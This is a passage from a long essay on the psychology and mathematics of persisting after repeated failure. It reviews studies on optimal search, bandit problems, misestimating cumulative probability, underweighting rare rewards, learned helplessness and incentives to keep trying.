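These students knew that their answers should depend on what they had been told, but they still had trouble using the misses as evidence. Believers in the law of small numbers read too much into a dry spell, so people can make too little or too much of misses, depending on how a problem looks.

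### Searches that shrink but never end

Research is like searching the desk, except that some places cost much more to search than others. Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, give the example of the search for how malaria spreads. After Alphonse Laveran found the parasite in 1880, researchers could look for it in soil, water, birds or mosquitoes. Finding nothing in the soil was a reason to doubt that their methods could detect the parasite. But if the methods did work, it was also a reason to expect the parasite in one of the remaining places.

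In their model, a researcher faces a continuous range of projects. At most one of them works, and there is some probability that none does. She can examine as many projects as she likes in each period, starting with the cheapest, and the cost of further projects rises without limit. Benkert and Letina prove that if starting the search is worthwhile, the best plan is to continue until she succeeds, which means she will search forever if no project works.

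The proof starts from the assumption that she stops. In her final period, she would have examined every project that was worth its cost, up to one that just broke even. But all of those projects failed, which makes the remaining ones more likely to succeed. Projects just beyond the break-even point are now worth slightly more than they cost, so stopping was a mistake.

This can involve very little searching. Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 1,000, that there is a 50% chance that it exists, and that once a researcher has examined a share x of the projects, examining a further small share s costs 100s/(1 − x). A researcher who considers only the current period would examine 80% of the projects in the first period, 8% in the second, 0.8% in the third, and so on. She never stops searching, but she never examines more than 89% of the projects. By the fourth period, the rest of her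 search is worth less than 1 to her, even before subtracting costs.

Benkert and Letina use their result to argue against other researchers' suggestion that a project should have an "alarm clock" to end it on time. They warn that outsiders may mistake a sensible long search for stubbornness. Their warning holds for a researcher who has already cut back her effort, but in this example an outsider who ended the project after three periods would do almost no harm. A better sign of trouble is a search that continues at full effort after many misses, when the remaining projects are costly.

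Hu and Zou (2024), in *Optimal Allocation Strategies in a Discrete-Time Exponential Bandit Problem*, reach a similar conclusion for a single project that may be worthless. Each miss on such a project makes success look less likely. Suppose a grant applicant is 90% sure that she has a 5% chance on each try, and thinks that otherwise she has no chance. With the same prize of 1,000 and cost of 30 per try, she should stop after 35 misses, when her confidence that she has any chance drops below 60%.

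That stopping point exists because an application is all or nothing. Hu and Zou model a person who divides her time between a risky project and a safe activity, and they assume that the first hours on the project in any period are the most productive. She should then reduce her hours as her confidence falls, but never to zero. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being sound, a sound project is worth twice as much as the safe activity, each period counts for 95% of the one before, and a full period of work on a sound project has a 63% chance of success. By their formulas, she will spend less than three full periods on the project in total, however long she keeps trying without success. If the project is sound, there is a 6% chance that she will never learn that it is.

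The total time is longest for tasks of moderate difficulty. With the same figures, it peaks at about 5.3 periods when a full period of work on a sound project has a 21% chance of success. If that chance is below about 10%, she should not start.

### When conditions change

The cases so far have had a fixed success rate, even if nobody knew what it was. In many activities the rate changes. Fish gather in shoals, and an employer who hires one person this month may be hiring several. Successes then come in clusters, and a run of misses can mean that a good period is over.

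*Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues, 2015) models an individual who decides at each moment whether to try or rest. Conditions are either good, with an 80% chance of success, or bad, with a 20% chance. A success scores 1, a miss scores −1, and resting scores 0. Conditions switch at random. The chance of a switch at each step is either 40% or 1%, and the individual has to learn which from experience. That chance changes very rarely.

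The best strategy in this world is often to give up after a few misses, especially after a long run of success. In a simplified case, a person knows that conditions switch only 1% of the time. After many successes in a row, she puts her chance of success on the next try at 79%. One miss lowers it to 76%, a second to 67%, a third to 49% and a fourth to 32%. A try loses on average when the chance is below 50%, though it may still be worth making for what she would learn.

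Resting gives her no new evidence. Her estimate recovers only because conditions may have improved in the meantime, so it recovers slowly if they rarely switch. After the fourth miss she thinks there is a 20% chance that conditions are good, and 20 steps of rest raise this to only 30%. If conditions switched 40% of the time, a single miss after many successes would lower her chance of success on the next try to 47%, and one step of rest would bring it back to 49%.

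In the full model, an individual with 20 successes gave up for longer after several misses than one with only five, because the long run of success was evidence that conditions rarely change. Individuals with no successes rested longest, since their misses also suggested that conditions were bad and would stay bad.

With this strategy, some individuals stay inactive when trying would be worthwhile. In the model, 9% of those in good, slowly changing conditions were resting in the long run. They were making the best use of what they had seen, though an observer who knew the conditions would think they had given up without reason. Trimmer and colleagues suggest that some behaviour that looks like depression may arise this way. Their evidence is the model, with no data on patients, and they set aside severe depression, where the harm is often clear.

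The result also depends on the assumption that good conditions turn bad as often as bad conditions turn good. Trimmer and colleagues point out that if these chances differed, a long run of successes could instead be evidence that conditions are generally good, giving the individual reason to persist through a few misses.

In other cases, a person's own successes use up the supply. Someone picking berries finds them quickly at first and then more slowly as the bush empties. According to the ecologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, which Plus Magazine explains with berry bushes, the picker should move on when her rate of picking falls to the average rate she could achieve overall, including the time spent walking between bushes. A slow spell can then be a reason to leave even if the bush still has berries.

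### When there are other things to try

If a person knows that her success rate is 5%, her misses never give her a reason to stop, but a better alternative may. Each try means giving up whatever she could have done instead, which can make stopping the better choice when new options are easy to find.

In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues worked out the best strategy for a person with a fixed number of tries and a large supply of options. Each option has its own unknown success rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can drop an option at any time and take a new one, but she can never go back to one she dropped.

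A person choosing among options should drop one as soon as its misses equal or outnumber its successes. A miss on the first try is enough, because that option then has only a 33% chance of success, while an untested one has a 50% chance on average. An option that has never missed is worth keeping. If an option has missed but has succeeded more often, the decision depends on how many tries are left.

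| Record so far | Drop the option if at least this many tries remain |
|---|---|
| 2 successes, 1 miss | 12 |
| 5 successes, 1 miss | 190 |
| 5 successes, 3 misses | 6 |
| 9 successes, 1 miss | 1,385 |
| 9 successes, 8 misses | 2 |

A moderately good option is worth keeping when she has few tries left, but with many left she has time to find something better and benefit from it. Over 100 tries, the best strategy goes through about nine options on average and earns most of its rewards from the last one. In a similar task run by Sukhov and colleagues, 3,632 people mostly behaved this way but kept poor options for too long.

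The advice to leave after one miss depends on the high average rate and the ready supply of new options, and Clara has neither. If every grant she could apply for has about a 5% chance, a rejection from one is weak evidence against it, and switching to another gains her very little.

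## Judging the chance of at least one success

The stopping rules for Clara and Ruth apply to one try at a time, but people often plan in batches. An applicant who plans to send twenty applications this year may want to know how likely she is to win at least one grant. At a known rate of 5%, the chance is 64%, the same as for twenty rolls of the die. Few people get close to that without a formula, and some guess too high while others guess too low.

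### Jars and buttons

The classic finding is that people underestimate the chance of at least one success. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they keep their estimate for a series too close to the chance of a single event, which makes it too low for "at least one success" and too high for "success every time". Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to anchoring, the habit of starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little. For example, someone judging the chance of at least one success in 20 tries, each with a 5% chance, would start from 5% and stop well short of the correct 64%.

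Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked American adults online to choose between two bets. One was on drawing at least one red marble in 20 draws from a jar of one red marble and 19 blue ones, putting the marble back each time, which wins 64% of the time. The other was on a single draw from a second jar. When the single draw had a 60% chance, 74 of 100 people chose it, although it was the worse bet. Two other groups had a single draw worth 65% or 70%, and almost the same number chose it (71 and 72), so some people may have just preferred a bet whose odds they could see. But three further groups, who estimated the chance of at least one red marble, also guessed far too low. They guessed 42% on average for 20 draws at 1 in 20, and 38% both for 100 draws at 1 in 100 and for 300 draws at 1 in 300. The correct answers are 63% or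 64%.

Yousif and Keil then replaced the jar with a button that has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a prize, and asked people to imagine pressing it 100 times. The chance of at least one prize is the same as for the jar of 100 marbles, and it is below 65%. Yet 71 of 100 people preferred the 100 presses to a single press with a 65% chance of a prize, and about half still preferred them when the single press had a 70% or 75% chance.

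Two more groups divided 100% among the possible numbers of successes, one for 20 draws from the jar and the other for 100 presses of the button.

| Number of successes | Jar, average estimate | Jar, correct | Button, average estimate | Button, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 35.9% | 25.3% | 36.6% |
| Exactly one | 23.3% | 37.7% | 47.2% | 37.0% |
| Two or more | 15.2% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

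According to these figures, people thought they had a 38% chance of at least one red marble and a 75% chance of at least one prize.

The evidence that people overestimate the chance with the button is weaker than the evidence that they underestimate it with the jar. When Yousif and Keil asked for the chance of at least one prize, the average answers were about 61%, 63% and 69% for 20, 100 and 300 presses, and none differed reliably from the correct figure. In a pilot, many people had answered either 100% or the rate for a single try, so the researchers told later participants that neither was right. Because this removed the most extreme errors in both directions, the averages cannot show how many people would otherwise have thought a prize certain.

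Yousif and Keil call their explanation the reservoir fallacy. People take "1 in 100" to mean almost exactly one prize per 100 presses, as if each press used up one of a limited stock of outcomes. This is close to Rabin's urn, where drawing all 100 balls is certain to produce the one success. Putting the marble back in the jar reminds people that nothing has been used up, so they avoid this mistake. The large share that people gave to exactly one prize fits the idea well.

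The reservoir fallacy explains why estimates for the jar are not too high, but not why they are so low. Anchoring could explain the low estimates, but it should also lower estimates for the button, whose stated rate is just as small. Yousif and Keil acknowledge that other differences may matter, such as how much control people feel they have over a draw or a press.

### Adding the rates

People who try to calculate the chance of at least one success often add the chances of the individual attempts. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) gives the example of a drug with a 5% risk of a harmful side effect each year. Over five years, the risk of having the side effect at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or just over 22%, while adding the yearly risks gives 25%.

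Another of their problems shows why adding the chances gives too high an answer. Each portion of a fruit has a 20% chance of causing stomach pains, and 1,000 people each eat three portions. The first portion makes 200 people ill. The second also makes 200 ill, but 40 of them were ill the first time, so there are 160 new cases. The third adds 128 more, so 488 people, or 49%, fall ill at least once. Adding the three 20% chances gives 60% because it counts a person who falls ill twice as two people.

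In general, n tries at a rate of p produce np successes on average, and

np = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …

The sum of the rates is therefore too high by the chance of at least two successes, plus the chance of at least three, and so on. This hardly matters while the sum is small. For the twenty-sided die, the sum is 2 percentage points too high after five rolls and 10 points too high after ten. After twenty rolls it reaches 100%, which is 36 points too high. If a person caps her answer at 100%, her error is largest at this point and then shrinks, because the true chance keeps rising and is 95% after 60 rolls.

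McCloy and colleagues describe experiments from 1997 in which the psychologist James Doyle asked people about contraceptives that might fail and natural disasters that might hit their homes, over periods from a month to 25 or 50 years. To estimate the chance of at least one such event, participants most often multiplied the yearly rate by the number of years. Some gave answers above 100%, and others dropped the method when they got that far. Nobody used the correct method. Other participants (28% for contraceptives and 16% for disasters) did not see that the chance must rise with time.

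McCloy and colleagues found that the right sequence of questions helps a good deal. They gave 37 people, mostly undergraduates in Dublin, three problems about risks over three years or three portions, and led them through each one step by step. For half of the participants, each question was only about the people who had escaped harm so far. This group got 22 of 24 answers right on average, and the others got about 15. Stating the risk as "30 out of every 100 people" or as "30%" made no reliable difference. A second experiment asked about people falling ill instead of people escaping illness. In it, 25 of 31 students given the more specific questions used the correct method, compared with 13 of 27 who weren't given them. These problems had only three steps and round numbers, though, and people can't work through 100 steps in their heads.

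### Answering with the wrong number

Other people do not add the chances at all. Niimi (2024), in *Probability of minority inclusion is underestimated*, told 429 people in Japan that 20% of the population has a certain blood type and asked how likely it was that a group of 30 included at least one such person. The answer is 99.9%, but the median estimate was 20%. About 16% answered "6", the average number of people with that blood type in a group of 30.

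In a later experiment, Niimi asked about a trait that 7% of students have, again in a group of 30, and had people explain their answers. Their explanations show how the same question can lead people to make errors in opposite directions.

| What people did | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Repeated the rate | 7% |
| Gave the average number of such students (0.07 × 30) as if it were a percentage | About 2% |
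| Worked out what share one student is of 30 | About 3% |
| Added the rates and stopped at 100% | 100% |
| Saw that the average number was above one, and judged a high chance from that | Often 90% or more |
| Correct calculation | 88.7% |

The median answer was 7%. Niimi gave another group the same numbers in a story about a medicine with a 7% chance of causing a headache, taken daily for 30 days, and their median was 11%. People repeated the rate or added rates more often for the medicine than for the students. So people seem to reason somewhat differently about a series of tries over time than about a group of people, though both estimates were far too low.

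The main difficulty is knowing what to calculate. Niimi asked 48 students how they would find the chance of at least one success, without asking for a result, and only one in eight described the correct method. Once they had the formula, 60% worked out the right answer on a computer.

Asking for the chance of *no* success may help. When Niimi asked how likely it was that a group of 30 had no student with the trait, the median answer was 40%. The correct figure is 11%, so the error is still large, but the answer implies a 60% chance of at least one such student, which is much closer to the correct 89% than 7% is.

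People overestimate the chance of getting no successes, even with coins. Urminsky (2014), in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, asked hundreds of people how likely each possible number of successes was in ten tries with a 50% chance, such as coin flips. Their average of five was correct, but they spread their estimates too widely (the variance was 4.9, where 2.5 is correct) and gave too much weight to extreme results such as none or all ten. People at a conference on decision research also spread their estimates too widely. Urminsky points out that this is odd if people believe in the gambler's fallacy, which should make ten heads in a row seem even less likely than it is. People may therefore allow for long runs when they consider a whole series in advance, but not expect a run to continue once they are in the middle of it.

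### After a hundred misses

None of these experiments followed people through a real run of misses, so applying them to someone who keeps trying is an inference. Suppose a woman tries 100 times at something that normally succeeds 1% of the time, and she starts out believing there is a 5% chance that success is impossible for her. How much 100 misses should raise that 5% depends on how likely they would be if her chance were the normal 1%. The table uses Bayes' theorem to show the result for several beliefs about that likelihood.

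| Her estimate of the chance of at least one success in 100 tries | Her suspicion that success is impossible, after 100 misses |
|---|---|
| 99% | 84% |
| 75% (implied by the estimates for the button) | 17% |
| 63% (correct) | 13% |
| 38% (average for the jar) | 8% |
| 1% (the rate for a single try) | 5% |

A person who thinks that 100 tries make success nearly certain will take the next miss as proof that something is wrong. But 37% of people in her position have not yet succeeded, and most of them have no reason to think they never will. Moderate errors do much less harm, and someone who shares the average view of the button ends up only slightly too suspicious.

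People who guess too low, by contrast, learn too little from their misses. They may also see no point in starting, since their chance of success seems hardly higher with 100 tries than with one. If so, people who start a long series are more likely to have guessed high, and overestimates would be more common among people in a dry spell than in Niimi's samples. This is speculation that none of these studies tested.

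### Choosing a whole series

A small chance can look better as part of a series than it does alone. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his colleagues a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses, his chance of losing money would have been about 1 in 2,300.

*Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* notes that one bet and 100 bets are different prospects, so a person can reasonably treat them differently. It is more puzzling when people choose differently because they see the same decisions together instead of one by one.

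The same holds for an applicant who knows that her success rate is 5%, pays 30 per application and stands to win 1,000. Judged one at a time, each application seems likely to lose money. But if she plans to continue until she wins, she has an 82% chance of coming out ahead, because she does so whenever the win arrives within 33 tries.

Experiments have mostly found that people choose more consistently, and accept favourable gambles more often, when they will play many times. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, studied people who chose the gamble with the better chance of winning but set a lower selling price on it than on the other gamble. This contradiction was less common when the researchers described the gambles as played 10 or 100 times.

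In seven studies with 2,391 people, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) found in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* that the benefit is smaller than earlier work had suggested. In one problem, people chose between a certain $60 and an 80% chance of $100, and in another, between a 25% chance of $60 and a 20% chance of $100. Both chances in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first, so under the standard theory of rational choice a person should prefer the same prize in both. Many people instead take the certain $60 in the first problem and the chance of $100 in the second.

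Earlier experiments had found that this inconsistency vanished when people would play their choice several times. In the studies by DeKay and colleagues that gave each person both problems, the share who showed it fell only from 56% for a single play to 48% for 10 or 100 plays. For a similar pair of problems, one with chances of 1% and 2%, the share fell from 61% to 47%. Yet over 100 plays the certain option pays $6,000, while the risky one pays about $8,000 and has far less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying under $6,000.

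Prompts to think about the long run had no reliable effect, and neither did skill with numbers. But several earlier studies that DeKay and colleagues review found that people were especially willing to accept a repeated gamble when they saw the chances of every possible total. This makes sense if people cannot work out those chances themselves. If so, telling an applicant that her twenty applications have a 64% chance of winning at least one grant would help her more than advising her to think of them as a series. The experiments only partly match her case, because their gambles ran for a fixed number of plays, whereas she may stop applying after her first success.

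## Why rare rewards make people stop trying

Yousif and Keil told people the odds for the jar and the button, but someone who sends out applications or manuscripts usually has to learn the odds from her own results. Psychologists call her choices decisions from experience. In a common laboratory version (Lejarraga, 2017), each button stands for an unknown set of prizes. A person clicks the buttons as often as she likes, sees one random outcome per click, and then decides which button to play for real. In other experiments, every click counts toward her earnings, even while she is still learning the odds.

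People who learn the odds from experience tend to choose as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are, which researchers call underweighting of rare events. If the rare outcome is a success, underweighting it makes trying seem less worthwhile than it is.

### What a small sample leaves out

One explanation is that people judge an activity by a few remembered outcomes. Suppose one try in ten succeeds and a person thinks back to five tries. The chance that she remembers no success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

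| Tries remembered | No success among them, at a 10% rate | No success among them, at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |

If one try in ten succeeds, samples of five remembered tries give the correct success rate on average. Any sample that includes a success gives a rate of at least 20%, and these overestimates balance the samples that give 0%. But a person deciding whether to try again has to say yes or no, and she will say no whenever her sample contains only misses.

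An applicant who pays 30 for a 5% chance of winning 1,000 should keep applying. But if she judges by five remembered applications, all five will be rejections 77% of the time, and applying will look like a waste of money. She would have to remember 14 applications to have an even chance of recalling a win.

### The 144 keys

Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, tested whether people stop trying for this reason. Twenty students at the Technion in Israel each saw 144 unmarked keys on a screen and pressed one on each of 100 trials. The first press of any key could win or lose money. Pressing the same key again neither won nor lost money, so students could avoid risk by repeating a key they had already pressed.

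Each student played two games, in varying order. In one, nine out of ten new keys cost a shekel (about 28 US cents) and one in ten paid ten shekels. In the other, the gains and losses were reversed. Nobody told the students this, so they had to work it out from the keys they pressed.

| Game | Nine new keys in ten | The tenth | Average per new key | Trials on which students pressed a new key, last 20 trials |
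|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying pays | −1 | +10 | +0.1 | 31% |
| Trying loses | +1 | −10 | −0.1 | 69% |

The best plan was to press a new key every time in the first game and never in the second. But the students pressed fewer and fewer new keys as the first game went on, and hardly cut back in the second. Fifteen of the 20 pressed more new keys in the second game, two pressed more in the first, and three showed no clear difference.

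Random mistakes cannot explain this pattern, because someone who roughly understood the games but often pressed the wrong key would still have tried more new keys in the game where doing so made money. A dislike of risk could explain why the students held back in the first game, but it should also have made them hold back in the second, where each new key carried a one-in-ten chance of losing ten shekels. Bad luck does not explain it either, because before the last 20 trials, their new keys had earned them an average of 0.08 shekels each in the first game and lost them 0.32 each in the second. The students seem to have responded to how often a new key paid rather than how much it paid on average.

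The mistakes cost the students very little, though. The best plan was worth only a tenth of a shekel more per trial than doing nothing, and Teodorescu and Erev paid each student for one trial picked at random. The experiment shows what people attend to when the difference is small, but not how much money they would give up this way.

### A model with a short memory

In Teodorescu and Erev's three-step model, the player starts each trial by either gathering information or relying on her past results. She gathers information by pressing a key at random, often at the start and less as the game goes on. If she relies on past results, she recalls a few outcomes from new keys and the same number from familiar keys, picks the group with the better average, and then chooses a particular key from that group.

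The version that fitted the data best assumed that players recall between one and eight past outcomes, with each number equally common. A rough calculation shows why this produces the students' behaviour. In the game where trying paid, a single ten-shekel prize outweighs up to nine losses, so a player who recalls at most eight outcomes presses a new key whenever one of them is a prize. If her past results match the true odds, the chance of that is 10% with a memory of one outcome and 57% with a memory of eight. The average over all eight memory sizes is 36%, compared with the students' actual rate of 31%. In the reversed game, the calculation gives 64%, compared with an actual rate of 69%.

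The model needs both random presses and limited memory. In a second experiment with 20 other students, every new key in a game paid the same amount, so remembering one outcome was enough to find the best plan. In the last 20 trials, the students pressed new keys on 75% of trials when each one paid 1, on 44% when each paid nothing, on 13% when each cost 1, and on 17% when each cost 10. They learned whether new keys won or lost, but some kept testing new keys that always lost, and others returned to familiar keys when new ones always paid. A model without random presses cannot reproduce this behavior. A model with random presses but a perfect memory predicts that players would avoid new keys in the original losing game, where students pressed them 69% of the time.

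A model fitted to existing results may fail on new ones, so Teodorescu and Erev randomly generated ten more games and used the model to predict how 40 new students would play them. The predicted and actual rates of pressing new keys correlated at 0.94. In one game, a familiar key always gave 1.5 points, while a new key gave 116 points with a 5% chance and otherwise lost 4, for an average of 2. Students pressed new keys on only 37% of trials. In another game, new keys usually gave more points than familiar ones but were worse on average, and students pressed them on 70% of trials.

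In the second half of these games, students made the better choice on 66% of trials where the usual outcome pointed towards it, and on 32% where the usual outcome was misleading. The model's success is not strong evidence about memory, however, because the chance that a new key would beat a familiar one, taken alone, correlated slightly better with the students' behaviour (0.96) than the model's predictions did. The model also explains other details, such as why students tried so many new keys at the start.

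### Predicting each outcome

People may underweight rare events for a different reason. In a 2009 experiment, people chose as if a rare loss was less likely than it was, but overestimated its probability when asked. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues studied this puzzle with 412 students in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (2019). In the basic game, a safe button always lost 3 points, while a risky one had a 15% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. Both lost 3 points on average. After 40 trials, the students also began to estimate the chance that the next outcome would be the 20-point loss.

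The students preferred the risky button, although their estimates of the chance of the loss averaged well above 15%. At the end of two of the three experiments, Szollosi and colleagues asked students how often they had seen the rare loss. The average answer was about 15, and the correct one was 18. So the students had a fairly good idea of the total, which makes it unlikely that they had forgotten most of what they saw.

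About 77% of the students changed their estimates according to how long ago the last rare loss had happened. They generally thought another loss was unlikely for about five trials and then increasingly likely, much as in the gambler's fallacy. Their choices usually followed their estimates. Szollosi and colleagues conclude that most students were trying to predict each outcome. On most trials they expected no loss and pressed the risky button, which was the better choice whenever no loss came. Their estimates rose and fell with their theories about the pattern, and because a 15% chance leaves more room for error above it than below, the average estimate was too high.

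A person who approaches rare successes this way asks whether the next try will succeed, and the best answer is nearly always no. She can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong to stop, because she hasn't considered how much a success is worth. But the rare outcome was the bad one in all of Szollosi and colleagues' games, so applying their explanation to rare successes is an inference. The two explanations are also compatible, since someone may look for patterns by recalling the few occasions that most resemble the present one.

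### Learned helplessness

Psychologists have a much older account of why people and animals stop trying. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that in 1967, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not escape later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different place, where escape was possible. Maier and Seligman argue that the lack of control caused this, not the shocks themselves.

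To separate the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them, experimenters pair the animals. One animal can end each shock, and its partner gets the same shocks but cannot end them. In *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975), rats that had learned to escape by jumping up did not become passive, but their partners did. The effect depended on how demanding the later escape task was. Earlier inescapable shocks made rats worse at escaping when they had to press a bar three times to end a shock, but made no difference when fewer presses were enough.

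Hiroto and Seligman (1975) used the same logic with people. One group heard a loud tone that they could turn off by pressing a button, another heard one that they could not turn off, and a third heard none. Other groups worked on problems that had a solution, problems that had none, or no problems at all. Everyone then did a new task, such as escaping a noise or solving anagrams, to test whether helplessness carried over from one task to another.

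On the classic account, a person or animal learns that its actions have no effect on what happens, expects this to continue, and so stops acting. Psychologists have used this idea as a model of depression. But the experiments, in which animals could not end the shocks they received, cannot show whether lack of control was what made them stop trying, because their efforts also always failed.

In a second paper, *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (2014), Teodorescu and Erev separated three reasons why someone might learn not to try: she has no control over the outcomes, the average reward is low, or trying is seldom rewarded (low reward prevalence). They found that helpless behaviour was not related to how much control people felt they had or to the average reward, and concluded that prevalence was the better predictor. Their model, in which people rely on small remembered samples,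 reproduced the results and offered an explanation of why people who rarely succeed feel that they have no control.

People's sense of control depends partly on how often things go well. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people tend to overestimate their control, especially when the outcome they want is common. Someone who seldom succeeds may therefore believe that nothing she does matters, even if that belief is a result of her dry spell and not the reason she stops.

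### A test with sliders

Hew and Bramley reached the opposite conclusion in *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026). They asked 93 people to play a game with three sliders, X, Y and Z, whose values drifted and affected one another through hidden links. Players had to work out the links as they went. Each round had 30 steps, and at each step a player could move X or Y and lose one point, or do nothing. The player earned five points whenever Z was in a target zone.

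In three training rounds, half of the players had good control because the links were steady and there was little random drift. The other half had weak, erratic links and a lot of drift. Separately, the target zone was twice as wide for some players as for others, which was meant to vary how common rewards were. In three test rounds, everyone had good control, but each player kept the same zone size as in training.

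Players who had trained with poor control made about 4.6 fewer moves per test round than the others. The size of the zone had no detectable effect on the number of moves, although players with the wide zone felt they had more control. Players who had trained with both poor control and a narrow zone scored no better in the test than if they had never touched the sliders.

The experiment is a weaker test of the prevalence account than it first appears. Hew and Bramley classified every training move by whether points followed it and whether the points would have come without it. Their counts show how often points followed a move, which is what a player judging by remembered results would notice.

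| Training group | Moves | Moves followed by points |
|---|---|---|
| Good control, wide zone | 1,242 | 28% |
| Good control, narrow zone | 1,454 | 17% |
| Poor control, wide zone | 1,512 | 10% |
| Poor control, narrow zone | 1,124 | 5% |

Poor control cut the share of moves followed by points from 22% to 8%, while the narrow zone cut it only from 18% to 12%. Because control changed prevalence more, the prevalence account also predicts that it would have the larger effect. The zone should still have had some effect under that account, but the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The margin of error on the zone's effect is about four moves per round, nearly as large as the effect of control.

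The two tasks also differ in whether skill helps. Trying a new key is a gamble, and skill cannot improve its odds. The sliders reward players for learning how the system works, and doing nothing rarely brought Z into the zone. A lack of control may therefore matter more in tasks that depend on skill, and low prevalence more in tasks that resemble a lottery. Hew and Bramley acknowledge that changing the width of the zone is a crude way to vary rewards. They also acknowledge that players with poor control faced both weaker links and more drift, so the experiment cannot show which of these made them passive.

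A dry spell in ordinary life usually combines rare success with a weak sense of control. A writer whose stories keep being rejected, for example, may also doubt that anything she changes will help. If that doubt is why she stops trying, it may help to show her that her choices affect the result. If she stops because successes are rare, it may help to arrange for some to come sooner. Behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which therapists encourage patients to resume old activities and try new ones, could work in either way. Teodorescu and Erev mention a 1996 study in which it reduced depression as much as the full cognitive-behavioural therapy it came from.

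### Why stopping early hides the mistake

A person who wrongly stops gets no further results that could correct her. Suppose 1,000 people take up something that succeeds one time in ten, and each gives up if the first five tries fail. About 590 will quit without a success. The other 410 carry on and find out that the rate is about 10%. If those who quit believe the rate is zero, the group's average estimate is about 4%. It will stay there, because only the people who already know the rate are still trying.

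Someone who is too optimistic keeps trying, so her own results eventually correct her, as happens to Rabin's investor with the analyst she keeps. Experience therefore corrects optimism more than pessimism, which the organisation researchers Jerker Denrell and James March called the hot stove effect in 2001. It can leave a group too pessimistic about risky activities even if each member draws sensible conclusions from what she has seen.

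The effect was weak in the experiments with the keys, where rare gains and rare losses influenced students about equally. Most of the students had found several prizes, and trying a new key took only one click. The effect could arise more easily in the game with a 5% chance of 116 points, where someone who pressed 18 new keys, about the average, had a 40% chance of never finding the prize.

Szollosi and colleagues showed their students what both buttons would have paid on every trial, and the students still preferred the risky one, so missing information is not the only reason for the mistake.

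### Paying people to try

If people give up because successes are rare, one remedy is to reward them for trying. Such schemes often work only while the money lasts, and people paid to go to the gym, for instance, tend to return to their old habits afterwards. Cohen, Shavit and Teodorescu (2024), in *Don't Give-Up*, suspected that many schemes reward the wrong thing, because a person can collect the money by repeating a poor option without ever looking for a good one.

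In one experiment, 216 people played a game with two sets of 12 unmarked keys. Each key in the "give-up" set was equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 points. Each key in the "try" set had a 90% chance of being worth 1 point and a 10% chance of being worth 14. Players lost 2 points the first time they pressed a key, but every press earned them the key's value, which stayed the same until the computer shuffled the keys at the end of the round. Each round had 12 presses. The best plan was to search the "try" set for a 14-point key and then keep pressing it, but even a player who searched nine keys would find one in only 61% of rounds.

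Everyone played 15 rounds of the basic game, then 15 with an added reward or penalty, then 15 of the basic game again. Cohen and colleagues compared how often people followed the best plan during the first nine presses of a round.

| Change in the middle rounds | Best choices during the change | Best choices after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 extra points for any "try" key | +11 points | +1 point |
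| 2 extra points for each new "try" key | +23 | +11 |
| 2-point penalty for any "give-up" key | +20 | +15 |
| 2-point penalty for "give-up" keys and for repeating a poor "try" key | +24 | +19 |

The figures are changes, in percentage points, from each group's first 15 rounds. Rewarding any try got people to leave the "give-up" keys, but many settled on a 1-point "try" key, which gave 3 points with the bonus. They had less reason to look for the 14-point keys, and when the bonus ended they mostly went back to giving up. Rewarding only new keys made up for the points people lost by searching, so they learned that searching could be worthwhile.

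The evidence for a difference between these two rewards is only suggestive. After the rewards ended, the gap between 1 and 11 points could have arisen by chance about 7% of the time. The groups also earned similar amounts in the final rounds, so better choices did not clearly earn more points. Every group had some reward or penalty, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have improved with practice alone.

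Many earlier studies had found that punishment discourages people from exploring, so Cohen and colleagues had expected the penalties to work less well than they did. They argue that a penalty for giving up affects exactly the people who give up, whereas a reward for good choices affects only those who already make some. Earlier penalties had also usually been for trying something new, but these were for settling for less.

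Cohen and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which researchers rewarded one group for choosing healthy foods that were new to them and another for any healthy choice. Only the first group was still eating better a year later.

### Persistence after irregular rewards

Rare rewards can also keep people going. Once rewards end, people and animals keep trying for longer if the rewards came irregularly than if every try was rewarded. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect (extinction is the fading of a habit that is no longer rewarded).

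This is partly sensible, because it takes longer to notice that rewards have ended if they were always rare. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the rewards have just stopped for good, and a 90% chance that they continue as before. Bayes' theorem gives how many misses in a row would make her at least 90% sure the rewards had stopped.

| Share of tries that paid before | Misses in a row needed |
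|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 42 |
| 5% | 86 |

Someone used to a 5% success rate could therefore go on for dozens of pointless tries without reasoning badly at any step.

Memory for similar occasions would have the same effect. A person who has always succeeded has never been through a run of misses that ended well, so her first dry spell is unfamiliar. Someone who has succeeded now and then has been through many dry spells that ended in success, and she recalls them during a new one.

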